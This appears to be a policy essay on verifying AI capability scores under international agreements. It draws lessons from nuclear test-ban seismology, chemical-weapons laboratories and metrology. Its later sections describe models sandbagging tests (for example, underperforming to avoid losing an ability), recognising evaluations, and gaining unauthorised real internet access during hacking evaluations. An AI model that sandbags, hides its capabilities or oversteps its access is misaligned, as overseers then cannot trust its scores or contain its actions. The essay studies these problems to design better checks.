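AI models improve quickly enough to affect the choice of guard band, whereas guides to measurement usually assume that the quantity being measured stays the same. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, the best success rate rose from 0% to 73% in about a year, an average gain of about 6 points a month. At that pace, the unharmonised guard band of 8 points represents about six weeks of progress, and the harmonised band of 3 points about two weeks. In Palisade's self-replication test, Claude models improved by about 8 points a month. Both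 rises are unusually steep, and scores change more slowly on tests that are nearly saturated or still far too hard.

When progress is this fast, a false alarm is often a slightly early warning. If a model that scores 48% triggers an obligation meant for 50%, its successor would probably have triggered it soon afterwards. The developer loses some weeks, which could still be a serious setback if the obligation is to halt and a rival keeps working. If progress slowed, a false alarm would last longer and precision would matter more.

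Harmonising the laboratories would narrow the guard band by about 5 points, or roughly a month of progress at AISI's pace. If the laboratories argue about a model's score for more than a month, the leading models may improve by more than the guard band narrowed. That model's weights do not change in the meantime, but its developer may be training the next model, and people may already be using the current one. The six-month wait for the results of Active Site's biology trial is a more extreme case of delay.

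Harmonisation is still worthwhile, partly because models improve in jumps, which can carry them over a narrow zone of doubt. GPT-5.5 scored roughly 15 to 20 points above GPT-5.4 on several hacking tests. If a developer's models improve by 18 points at a time, and the zone of doubt extends one guard band either side of the threshold, then without harmonisation the zone is 16 points wide and the developer has about a 90% chance of producing a model that falls inside it as it crosses the threshold. With harmonisation, the zone is 5 to 6 points wide and the chance is about 30%. If a developer deliberately kept its models just below the threshold, they would fall in the zone more often.

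The laboratories should therefore harmonise their methods before a model comes close to the threshold. They could practise on older open-weight models, settle their prompts and code, and measure how much their scores differ. When a new model did come close, they would need only to run the agreed test and confirm the highest score. To discourage stalling, they could set a deadline of, say, three weeks for resolving disagreements. If they missed it, the highest score would stand until they reached agreement.

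## Treaties that already rest on disputed measurements

Rival governments have tied obligations to uncertain measurements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of their nuclear tests even though neither could measure it exactly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention let each other's laboratories decide whether a sample contains a banned weapon. National measurement institutes accept each other's calibrations. These arrangements differ in what the parties compared, who could see the method and what they did when results disagreed.

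### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Monitors could have checked compliance with any of these limits from abroad, so the choice of 150 probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with what could be measured.

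The two countries planned to estimate each other's yields from seismic waves, which a large underground explosion sends around the world. Analysts averaged the size of the waves at many stations to get a magnitude, M, and then used a formula based on past explosions of known yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the magnitude M multiplies the estimated yield. If B were 0.8, a magnitude that was 0.24 too high would double the estimate. The United States kept its values of A and B secret, so Soviet scientists could not check the calculation.

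The bias correction allows for differences in the rock. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet test therefore looked larger than an American test of the same yield. The United States already knew such errors could be large, because the Nevada formula had given a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device it exploded in Alaska in 1965.

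Experts expressed the remaining uncertainty as a factor. A factor of 2 means that 95% of measurements fall between half and twice the true yield.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range for a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| One type of seismic wave, no calibration at the Soviet site | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several types of wave combined, no calibration | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Several types of wave, calibrated with explosions of known yield | about 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

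Combining estimates from different types of wave helps because their random errors partly cancel. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z, so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. Combining methods doesn't remove the bias from the rock, which only calibration can do. Similarly, extra runs of an AI test cannot remove a laboratory's persistent error.

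The Nixon and Ford administrations thought a factor of 2 was good enough. They expected to detect repeated cheating, and saw little military advantage in a single test somewhat over the limit. The parties also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly.

### How the uncertainty became an accusation

Both countries observed the limit from 1976 without ratifying the treaty, and American monitors soon reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977, a scientific panel advising the monitors agreed that the formula needed a bias correction. But to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. Suppose the full correction would have divided every estimate by 3. Because the correction applies on a logarithmic scale, half of it would divide them by only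 1.7, and a legal 150-kiloton test would appear as 260 kilotons.

The panel had a defensible reason for caution, but it built the safety margin into the measurement, where politicians could mistake it for evidence. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring laboratories to report their best estimates and putting any safety margin in the decision rule, where both sides can see it.

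The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had best estimates above 150 kilotons. About as many American tests did when analysts measured them the same way. Random scatter would produce this pattern if both countries tested up to the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology.

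Officials made the uncertainty sound worse than it was. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were independent, a country that tested at 300 kilotons twice would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of escaping notice both times.

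Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the problem to delay one. Both favoured a ban, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account is not independent of that study. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, instead argued that remote seismic methods were too inaccurate for effective verification. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had access to classified evidence, ruled out any major Soviet violation in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990). It could not tell whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or had slightly exceeded the limit a few times, and it considered that doubt a sufficient reason to negotiate better checks.

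### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

In 1987, senior specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to compare their methods of measuring yield on real explosions. Each country set off one device, the first in Nevada in August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan in September, and scientists from both sides took measurements on site. Neither government had to accept the other's method beforehand. The Reagan administration openly hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to accept its own method, CORRTEX, which Reagan Library (1988) describes as "the most accurate technique available".

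CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and analysts estimate the yield from how fast this happens. The US government claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but only for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the cable's distance from the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which window of data the analyst chose. For an earlier American test of 62 kilotons, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a narrower one of 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. Analysts knew which window to use from experience with similar tests, much as an AI evaluator learns which scaffold suits a model.

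According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit of 150, while the distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. American officials said the test was clearly below 150, and the readings were compatible with that, given CORRTEX's margin of error. But if the treaty had counted every reading above 150 as a violation, the United States would have been in violation by its own preferred method, at a test with Soviet witnesses present.

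The treaty's 1990 protocol allowed both methods. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use a CORRTEX-type measurement, record seismic waves at three stations inside the testing country, or do both. Above 35 kilotons, the other side could inspect the site. The testing country had to give 200 days' notice and describe the rock. If it planned an unusual arrangement of the explosives, the other side could demand a standard "reference test" for comparison.

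The protocol also protected each side from the other's equipment. For the on-site method, the visitors brought two identical sets of the main instruments. The host chose one for the measurement and could take the other away to inspect for up to 30 days. Afterwards the visitors made two identical copies of the data, and the host chose which to keep. The visitors could not look inside the container that held the bomb. The two sides could raise disagreements about compliance in a joint commission, but it had no neutral member to settle them. Neither government could publish the measurements without the other's consent.

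The Senate committee thought these measures were sufficient, although tests slightly above the limit might still go undetected. Its judgement was never checked against Soviet tests under the treaty, because the Soviet Union held its last one in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force. The evidence that the methods satisfied both sides therefore comes mainly from the joint experiment and the ratification that followed. Some participants valued the personal contact more than the data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result.

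### Chemical weapons laboratories

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may need to know whether a soil sample contains traces of a nerve agent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, relies on national laboratories that have earned the status of "designated laboratory". As of August 2024, there were 30 in 25 countries (OPCW, 2024).

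Laboratories take proficiency tests to earn and keep the status. They receive samples and have about two weeks to identify any relevant chemicals in them, without being told which, if any, are present. Participants know how samples are prepared and results are evaluated, because the announcement of a test lists the numbered documents that set out these procedures (OPCW, 2026).

Laboratories from rival countries help to grade each other. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a round in which 22 laboratories took part, including America's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A laboratory of China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences evaluated their reports and gave 19 A's, two B's and a C. Livermore has graded other rounds. The OPCW publishes a test schedule in advance, and designated laboratories volunteer to assist,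 as OPCW (2025) shows for 2026 and 2027.

Laboratories must normally take a test every year. Under the rule in OPCW (2026), a laboratory's last three grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. This rule is strict enough that about 15% of laboratories would fall short over three tests if they all had the chances of each grade implied by the round that China graded. A laboratory that reports a chemical that was not in the sample fails the test outright, because the same mistake in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a state.

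OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that a laboratory that fails can be suspended or lose its designated status completely. Either way, it stops receiving real samples from inspections but can do other work in the meantime. The OPCW can therefore remove a weak laboratory from sensitive cases without expelling its country from the system.

When inspectors send a sample away for analysis, the Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to examine it. The inspected state can keep a portion of the sample or take a duplicate. The OPCW also adds control samples, whose contents it knows, to check the laboratories' work.

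These precautions do not prevent political disputes. In 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister then said a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, BZ. The OPCW replied that a chemical related to BZ came from a control sample its own laboratory had prepared. Russia continued to deny responsibility, which chemical analysis could not settle. But the OPCW could answer the claim about BZ quickly because it had a record of what was in each sample.

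### National measurement institutes

A factory in Shanghai can use a weight that China's national measurement institute has calibrated, and a customer in Chicago can trust the calibration without having it repeated. This works through the CIPM MRA, an arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures that the directors of national institutes from 38 countries signed in 1999. The American, Chinese and Russian institutes all take part.

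Their trust rests on published comparisons. One institute, the pilot, sends a stable object such as a metal weight to the others in turn, with written instructions. Each measures it and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's result. The participants then calculate a reference value, and each institute's difference from it is

d = x − x_ref

where x is the institute's result. A public database lists d with its uncertainty, along with the measurements that each institute says it can perform and how accurately. If an institute's d is larger than its uncertainty allows, the institute has to find the cause, claim less accuracy or withdraw the claim.

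When a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the institute to check its arithmetic, but does not say how large the discrepancy is or in which direction. If the institute finds no mistake, the result stands. This prevents the institute from adjusting its work until it matches the others. In the AI testers' 2024 pilot exercise, by contrast, the three governments compared scores and then debugged together, so Singapore's team knew that its score on the mathematics test was too low before correcting it. The correction was probably right, but a blind check first would have made it more convincing.

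Even after the debugging, the British and American scores in that pilot differed by more than their published margins allowed. The metrologists' rule would require metrology institutes in that position to explain the gap or publish wider margins. AI testers currently have no such duty, and a margin that is too narrow makes a laboratory look more precise than it is.

Even careful measurement institutes can disagree about the kilogram. After a new definition took effect in 2019, their independent methods of producing a kilogram did not agree closely enough, so since 2021 they have used a consensus value. Such averaging works less well for AI scores, because poor elicitation mostly lowers them.

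### Where the analogy breaks down

A nuclear explosion has a definite yield, which the scientists who conducted the test can measure independently by analysing radioactive debris. Seismologists can use those measurements to correct their formula for estimating yield. No one can independently measure what an AI model can do. The best available figure is the highest score anyone has obtained honestly, and a more skilful tester may soon raise it.

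Explosions are also hard to keep secret. Seismic stations around the world easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so each superpower had its own data before it asked for access. A closed model produces no such signal, so a rival can't measure it unless the developer cooperates or releases the weights.

Hiding a model's capabilities would probably also cost much less than hiding a nuclear test. The Senate committee considered a plan to muffle a 300-kiloton test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Preparing the cavity would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States might still have noticed. A state can make a model look weak by choosing a small token budget and a poor scaffold. A developer that has tested its own model thoroughly also knows roughly how much a weaker test will miss, whereas a state cheating on a nuclear treaty could not know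 in advance whether the random error in a particular measurement would help or hurt it.

Chemical analysis is closer to AI evaluation in this respect, because an unskilled chemist can miss traces that a skilled one would find. The OPCW deals with this by testing the chemists. But its laboratories mainly have to determine whether a particular substance is present, and sarin has the same molecular structure whoever analyses it. "Can carry out a serious cyberattack" has no such fixed definition, so two competent laboratories may choose different tasks to test for it.

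Capability tests can also go out of date quickly. A set of hacking tasks can become too easy within months, whereas a kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, so the superpowers could argue about measurement for 14 years and still apply the original limit. In one way, models are easier to compare than physical weights or soil, because a model file doesn't decay and can be copied perfectly, and a digital fingerprint can confirm that two copies match. But a developer can retrain a model at any time, and a better scaffold can make even an unchanged file more capable. A certificate for a model would therefore have to name the exact version, the protocol and the date.

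The national institutes also want to agree, because agreement makes trade easier and no country loses a strategic advantage by agreeing on the length of a metre. AI test results would benefit some countries and disadvantage others, so the seismic dispute is a better guide to how governments would behave. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the institutions judging whether test limits were verifiable were themselves opposed to stricter limits.

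Research on AI treaties has mostly focused on things that are easier to measure than a model's capabilities. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, set out ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs, none of which measures what a finished model can do. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule that would stop training if a model's hacking ability reached a certain level "as measured by some objective benchmark". Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify AI treaties, given substantial preparation, but bases this on inspecting computer chips. Inspectors can count chips and the calculations they perform, so the nuclear precedent fits them fairly well, but it offers much less support for a rule that relies on a capability benchmark.

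### What AI testers could borrow

Proficiency testing transfers best because it measures the tester's skill, which is the main source of error in AI evaluations. The organisers would need models whose ability they already know. They could make one by training an open-weight model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, then using the phrase to measure what the model can do. The laboratories would receive the model without the phrase and try to recover the ability through better prompts or further training.

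A round might include one such model, one that cannot do the tasks, and one that has only memorised the published answers. A laboratory would lose marks for missing the hidden ability, and fail if it reported danger in either of the others. As in the chemists' tests, a laboratory from one country could prepare the models and another from a rival country could grade the reports. The organisers could use harmless programming or mathematics tasks, so nobody would have to share dangerous material.

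Passing would show that a laboratory can find deliberately hidden abilities, but not that it can bring out everything a new and stronger model can do. Laboratories would also need to retake the test more than once a year, since a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

Split testing, in which at least two laboratories examine the same sample, should be easy to apply to open-weight models. The OPCW's director-general chooses the laboratories for real samples, which matters because an accused state then cannot send the evidence only to friendly ones. Split testing of closed models requires a technical way to give a second laboratory access without letting it copy the weights.

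Joint calibration would have to change more for AI. The superpowers could compare their methods on an explosion whose yield one side knew. AI testers have no known true score to compare against, but they could at least find out why their scores differ. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each tested two open-weight models, one from each country, first with its own scaffold and prompts and then with the other's. If a model scored 40% with the American set-up and 55% with the Chinese one in both laboratories, the set-up would explain the gap. If the same set-up gave different scores in the two laboratories, they would have to look for differences in software, internet access or marking. The exercise would also show whether either country's scaffold works badly with the other's models.

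The 1990 protocol included a provision to keep measurement skills in use. If a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other country could still take on-site measurements of two of the tester's largest tests that year. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee each side a few joint evaluations a year, even when no model is near a threshold. The laboratories would then have recent experience of each other's methods before a result was disputed, whereas the superpowers began only after years of accusations.

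## How one state could check another's test

Two governments that agreed to regular joint evaluations would still have to settle several practical matters before testing began. Suppose an agreement between the United States and China applies to any model that completes more than half of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and an American company reports a score of 38% for a closed model. To check that score, Chinese testers need to know which model they are testing, how freely they may use it, whose computers it runs on and what each side will learn. They could download an open-weight model and start work, but the American side, which benefits from a low score, controls every step of their access to a closed one.

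### Is it the right model?

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one parameter of a model changes its fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the parameters. The company could therefore give the testers a fingerprint without revealing the model. If it does so before it sees the test, someone both sides trust can detect a later switch to a different model by recalculating the fingerprint from the file that is actually running.

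Fingerprints would have distinguished the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that shared a name but got different results in AISI's tests. But a fingerprint also changes when a company compresses a model's parameters to serve customers more cheaply, even though the model stays nearly the same. The parties would therefore have to register every version in use and decide which ones to test.

Testers who connect over the internet can't see the file. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that an outside evaluator normally cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. Anthropic built FlashProve with academic and industry partners to try to solve this problem. The company first commits to a model by publishing a value calculated from its parameters. It can then attach a mathematical proof to any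 reply, showing that the committed model produced it. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing else about the parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

Proving every reply would be slow. Anthropic's team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, and one high-end chip could prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. If that speed held for long texts, proving a single hacking attempt of 50 million tokens would take one chip more than five days. Proving five full-length attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks would take 100 chips nearly three weeks.

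Spot checks would be much cheaper. The testers could collect all the replies, then choose some at random and demand proofs for those. If a share s of the replies came from a different model, the chance that n random checks would miss the substitution is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If 5% of replies were substituted, 60 checks would detect the substitution more than 95% of the time. One chip could produce the proofs for all 60 checks in about ten minutes if each request were about 1,000 tokens long. Later spot checks on replies to ordinary customers could show whether the company was still using the model it had submitted.

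A distrustful government can inspect FlashProve's code, which is public. The code includes a slow verifier written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a faster verifier for everyday use. But the team does not promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The testers would worry that an error in the verifier could make them accept a false proof, while the model's owner would worry that an error in the proof-generating software could leak information about the model.

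None of these methods can rule out that the owner has a stronger model elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates checking declared models from finding undeclared computing. Its methods for finding undeclared computing cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A state would struggle to hide the training of a new leading model on that scale, but it could train a tested model further with far fewer chips. The parties would therefore need to check the models in use repeatedly, and the tester should choose which running copy to examine.

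### How much access the testers get

Testers with the right model may still be unable to measure what it can do. The table compares four levels of access.

| Access | What testers can do | What the owner risks | Why a low score may still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public version, over the internet | Ask questions and run agents | Little more than with any customer | The model may refuse tasks it could do |
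| A version without refusals | Measure ability with safeguards off | Misuse or theft of the access | The testers' scaffold may be poor, or the model may be sandbagging |
| Further training on the owner's servers | Try to bring out abilities that prompts miss | Exposure of training tools and methods | The training may be too weak, or aimed at the wrong skill |
| The parameters | Run, retrain and examine the model freely | Loss of the model itself | The testers may lack skill or computing power |

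A trigger based on what a determined attacker could do needs at least the second level, because thieves or rival governments could remove a model's refusals. The third level matters when the testers suspect that someone has weakened the model. It would also let them test a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, since knowledge that returns after a little training was probably never removed.

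Current tests of closed models often provide less than this, even when the organisations cooperate. METR (2026) reports that for its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access over the internet and could see the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, but its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview. The assessment covered the model's ability to do AI research, not cyberattacks or biology. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

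A government could not rely on its rival's 212 scores in this way, but it could check them for inconsistencies. A model that does very well at ordinary programming but very badly at finding flaws in code would deserve a closer look. The mismatch would justify more testing but would not prove cheating, because the owner might have an innocent explanation, such as having left hacking material out of the training data.

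Owners have good reason to limit access even when they trust the tester, because a tester with access to several companies' unreleased models is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

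### The double secrecy problem

The owner will not hand over the model's parameters, because a rival that copied them would have the model permanently. The tester will not hand over the questions either, because the owner could train the model to pass or fail them. Some biology questions are also themselves hazardous, and any government's questions reveal what it knows and fears.

If the test runs on the owner's servers, the owner can record every question. FlashProve would not change this, because the owner has to enter a prompt into the model to answer it. Running the test in the tester's laboratory instead would give the tester the model's parameters. Today's evaluators mostly accept the first arrangement and trust the developer not to misuse what it sees. Rivals could adopt it if the testers used each question only once, but replacing the questions would be expensive, and each new set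 would add sampling error.

At a neutral site, neither side would control the building. The site could be fairly small. In the comparison Anthropic's team used to evaluate FlashProve, eight chips were enough to run Llama 4 Maverick, whereas training a leading model takes thousands. Guards from both countries could watch the same few racks. But the model's owner would still worry that the machines could leak the model's parameters, and the tester would worry that they could leak the test questions.

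Sealed computing is the most ambitious proposal. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from whoever operates the machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using it to run evaluations without giving either party access to the other's sensitive data. A sealed test could work like this:

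1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on exactly what it may output.
2. The owner records a fingerprint of the model, and the tester records one of the questions, so that neither can change them later.
3. Each side encrypts its own material and loads it onto the machine.
4. The chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. Each side checks the statement and then releases its key.
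5. The program runs the test inside the protected environment.
6. Both sides receive the score with the fingerprints attached, and the machine erases everything else.

The chip is the weak point in this scheme. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. China would have particular reason to worry about loading its best model onto a chip designed by an American company. The parties could buy a batch of servers, pick one at random for the test and take others apart to look for hidden functions, as with the duplicate instruments in the 1990 nuclear-testing protocol.

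A perfectly sealed test could also produce an authentic result that is wrong, because nobody could read the transcripts to find faulty tasks or cheating. The transcripts have to stay sealed because they contain both the questions and the model's work. The parties could let the program release a small random sample of transcripts and retire those questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust could carry out the evaluation. That system could then check the transcripts without revealing them, but the two sides would have to agree on it and first test it for bias towards either side's models.

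Testers need repeated attempts to learn which prompts and tools work best with a model, so a single sealed run would probably understate its ability. They could instead tune the prompts and tools over several weeks on harmless practice tasks, with transcripts open to both sides, and use the sealed environment only for the final test on secret tasks.

The parties would also need to negotiate what the test reports. Reporting only whether the model scored above or below the threshold reveals the least about the model, but the parties could not tell whether the result fell within the margin of error. Reporting the score, the number of runs and the spread between them would be more useful and still reveal little about how the model works.

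Hacking tests need a secure boundary around the whole simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. An outside partner had built all the test environments. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access to the real internet. If the same mistake happened in a joint test meant to build trust, one state's model could attack computers in the other's territory.

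### What is ready, and what the verification reports expect

Scher and Thiergart are cautiously optimistic about verifying AI agreements, as are Baker and colleagues, but neither group thinks the most secure technical methods are ready. The table lists the main options for checking a test.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the parameters | Two files are identical | Usable now, on a computer both sides trust |
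| Cryptographic proof of a reply | The committed model wrote it | Public prototype since November 2026, too slow for routine use on every reply |
| Trusted execution environment on current chips | Only approved code handled the model and questions | Basic versions are close, but may not resist a state |
| Tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip | The chip did the work its owner declared | Under two years to design and test one version, by an estimate from 2024 |
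| Computing site guarded by both sides | Neither side controlled the machines | Needs building and agreement on security |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff know of no substitution or hidden model | Usable soon, with uncertain reliability |

Scher and Thiergart gave the estimate of under two years, and thought engineers could then fit the device to existing chips. They add that most of the methods they studied need years of research. But they think many agreements could be verified at short notice if governments have the political will, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras do not need chips that report their own location.

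Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six largely independent layers of checking:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected. The researchers found a plausible way to address every practical obstacle they identified. But they expect that determined states could get around the chip-based methods and the external devices until substantial further research is done, and they give no date for that.

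Methods that rely on people could start soonest. Wasil and colleagues mention the US securities regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. They also warn that a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Such methods may work better against a secret data centre than against a doctored test, because hundreds of people might know about the data centre, while a few engineers could doctor a test by preparing a weaker copy of the model.

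Both groups also recognise a problem that secure chips cannot solve. Scher and Thiergart say that the science of evaluations is at an early stage, so testers may be unable to measure many important properties of AI systems even when they can prove which model they tested. Baker and colleagues make the same point about rules, noting that proof that a model scored below Y on a test does not show that Y was the right threshold.

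### Scores that are lower than the model's ability

Secure hardware can accurately record a score that is too low because the model deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of multiplication problems correctly when it had a reason to do well, but 34% when it had read that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic ability. Sandbagging can therefore lower a score by far more than any guard band based on differences between laboratories would cover. The experiment used an old model in an artificial situation, so it does not show how often this happens in real evaluations.

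A model can adjust its behaviour for a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model treats a test like ordinary work, although a model that recognises a test may not underperform on it.

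Models' awareness of being tested has already affected how outside reviewers weigh evidence. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mainly disagreed with Anthropic because this awareness might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's alignment. METR's concern was whether the model would behave well outside a test, whereas the corresponding concern for capability tests is that a model can do more than it shows. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report begins its main argument by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its listed limitations include that those capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of testing more common, than the company believes.

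Testers who can see only a model's answers are poor at detecting deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that examine a model's internal workings seemed promising in early experiments but also proved vulnerable. Further training was much better at recovering ability, and training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the underperforming models' full performance.

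That result strongly supports the third level of access, but training the model has two drawbacks. First, training also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement alone does not prove deception. The testers could give an agreed reference model the same training and see whether the suspect model improved much more. Second, a correct demonstration of a dangerous task may be more sensitive than the question. In biology, the testers might have to load the answers they most want to keep secret onto a machine near their rival's model.

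To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, though, the testers don't have to prove why training raised its score. If a modest amount of training raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, an attacker with the parameters could do the same, so the higher score is the one that matters. The parties would need to agree in advance on how much training counts as eliciting a skill, because enough training would teach it to a model that never had it.

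Accusing a state of cheating requires stronger evidence. Suppose a detection method catches 80% of weakened models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and that one submitted model in ten is weakened. Out of 100 submissions, it would flag eight weakened models and nine honest ones, so more than half of the accusations would be false. An agreement could avoid many disputes over false accusations if a flag led to more access and another test, without a finding of guilt.

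A state with an incentive to test its model weakly has the same incentive to submit a weakened version to a rival's tests, and it may know roughly what those tests will cover. Both governments would want to detect a model that sandbags without its owner's involvement, because it could deceive them both. When the owner arranges the underperformance, only the tester wants to detect it, and the owner decides how much access the tester gets. An owner that refuses to allow further training should therefore face a consequence. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, its model would count as above the threshold until it permitted the agreed tests.

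### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic gives some idea of how much outside checking can achieve when both sides want it to succeed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) drew on unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this kind of assessment to Google, Meta and OpenAI, but no Chinese company took part.

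The most relevant case is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

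A judgement that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited holds only until the developer builds a more capable one, and only if the tests found everything the model can do. It would therefore be least reassuring about a rival whose models were improving quickly and might be sandbagging, which is the case where a state would most need reassurance.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

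More access did not mean that the public learned more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms which important evidence was missing. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a government that saw everything might have disagreed with METR.

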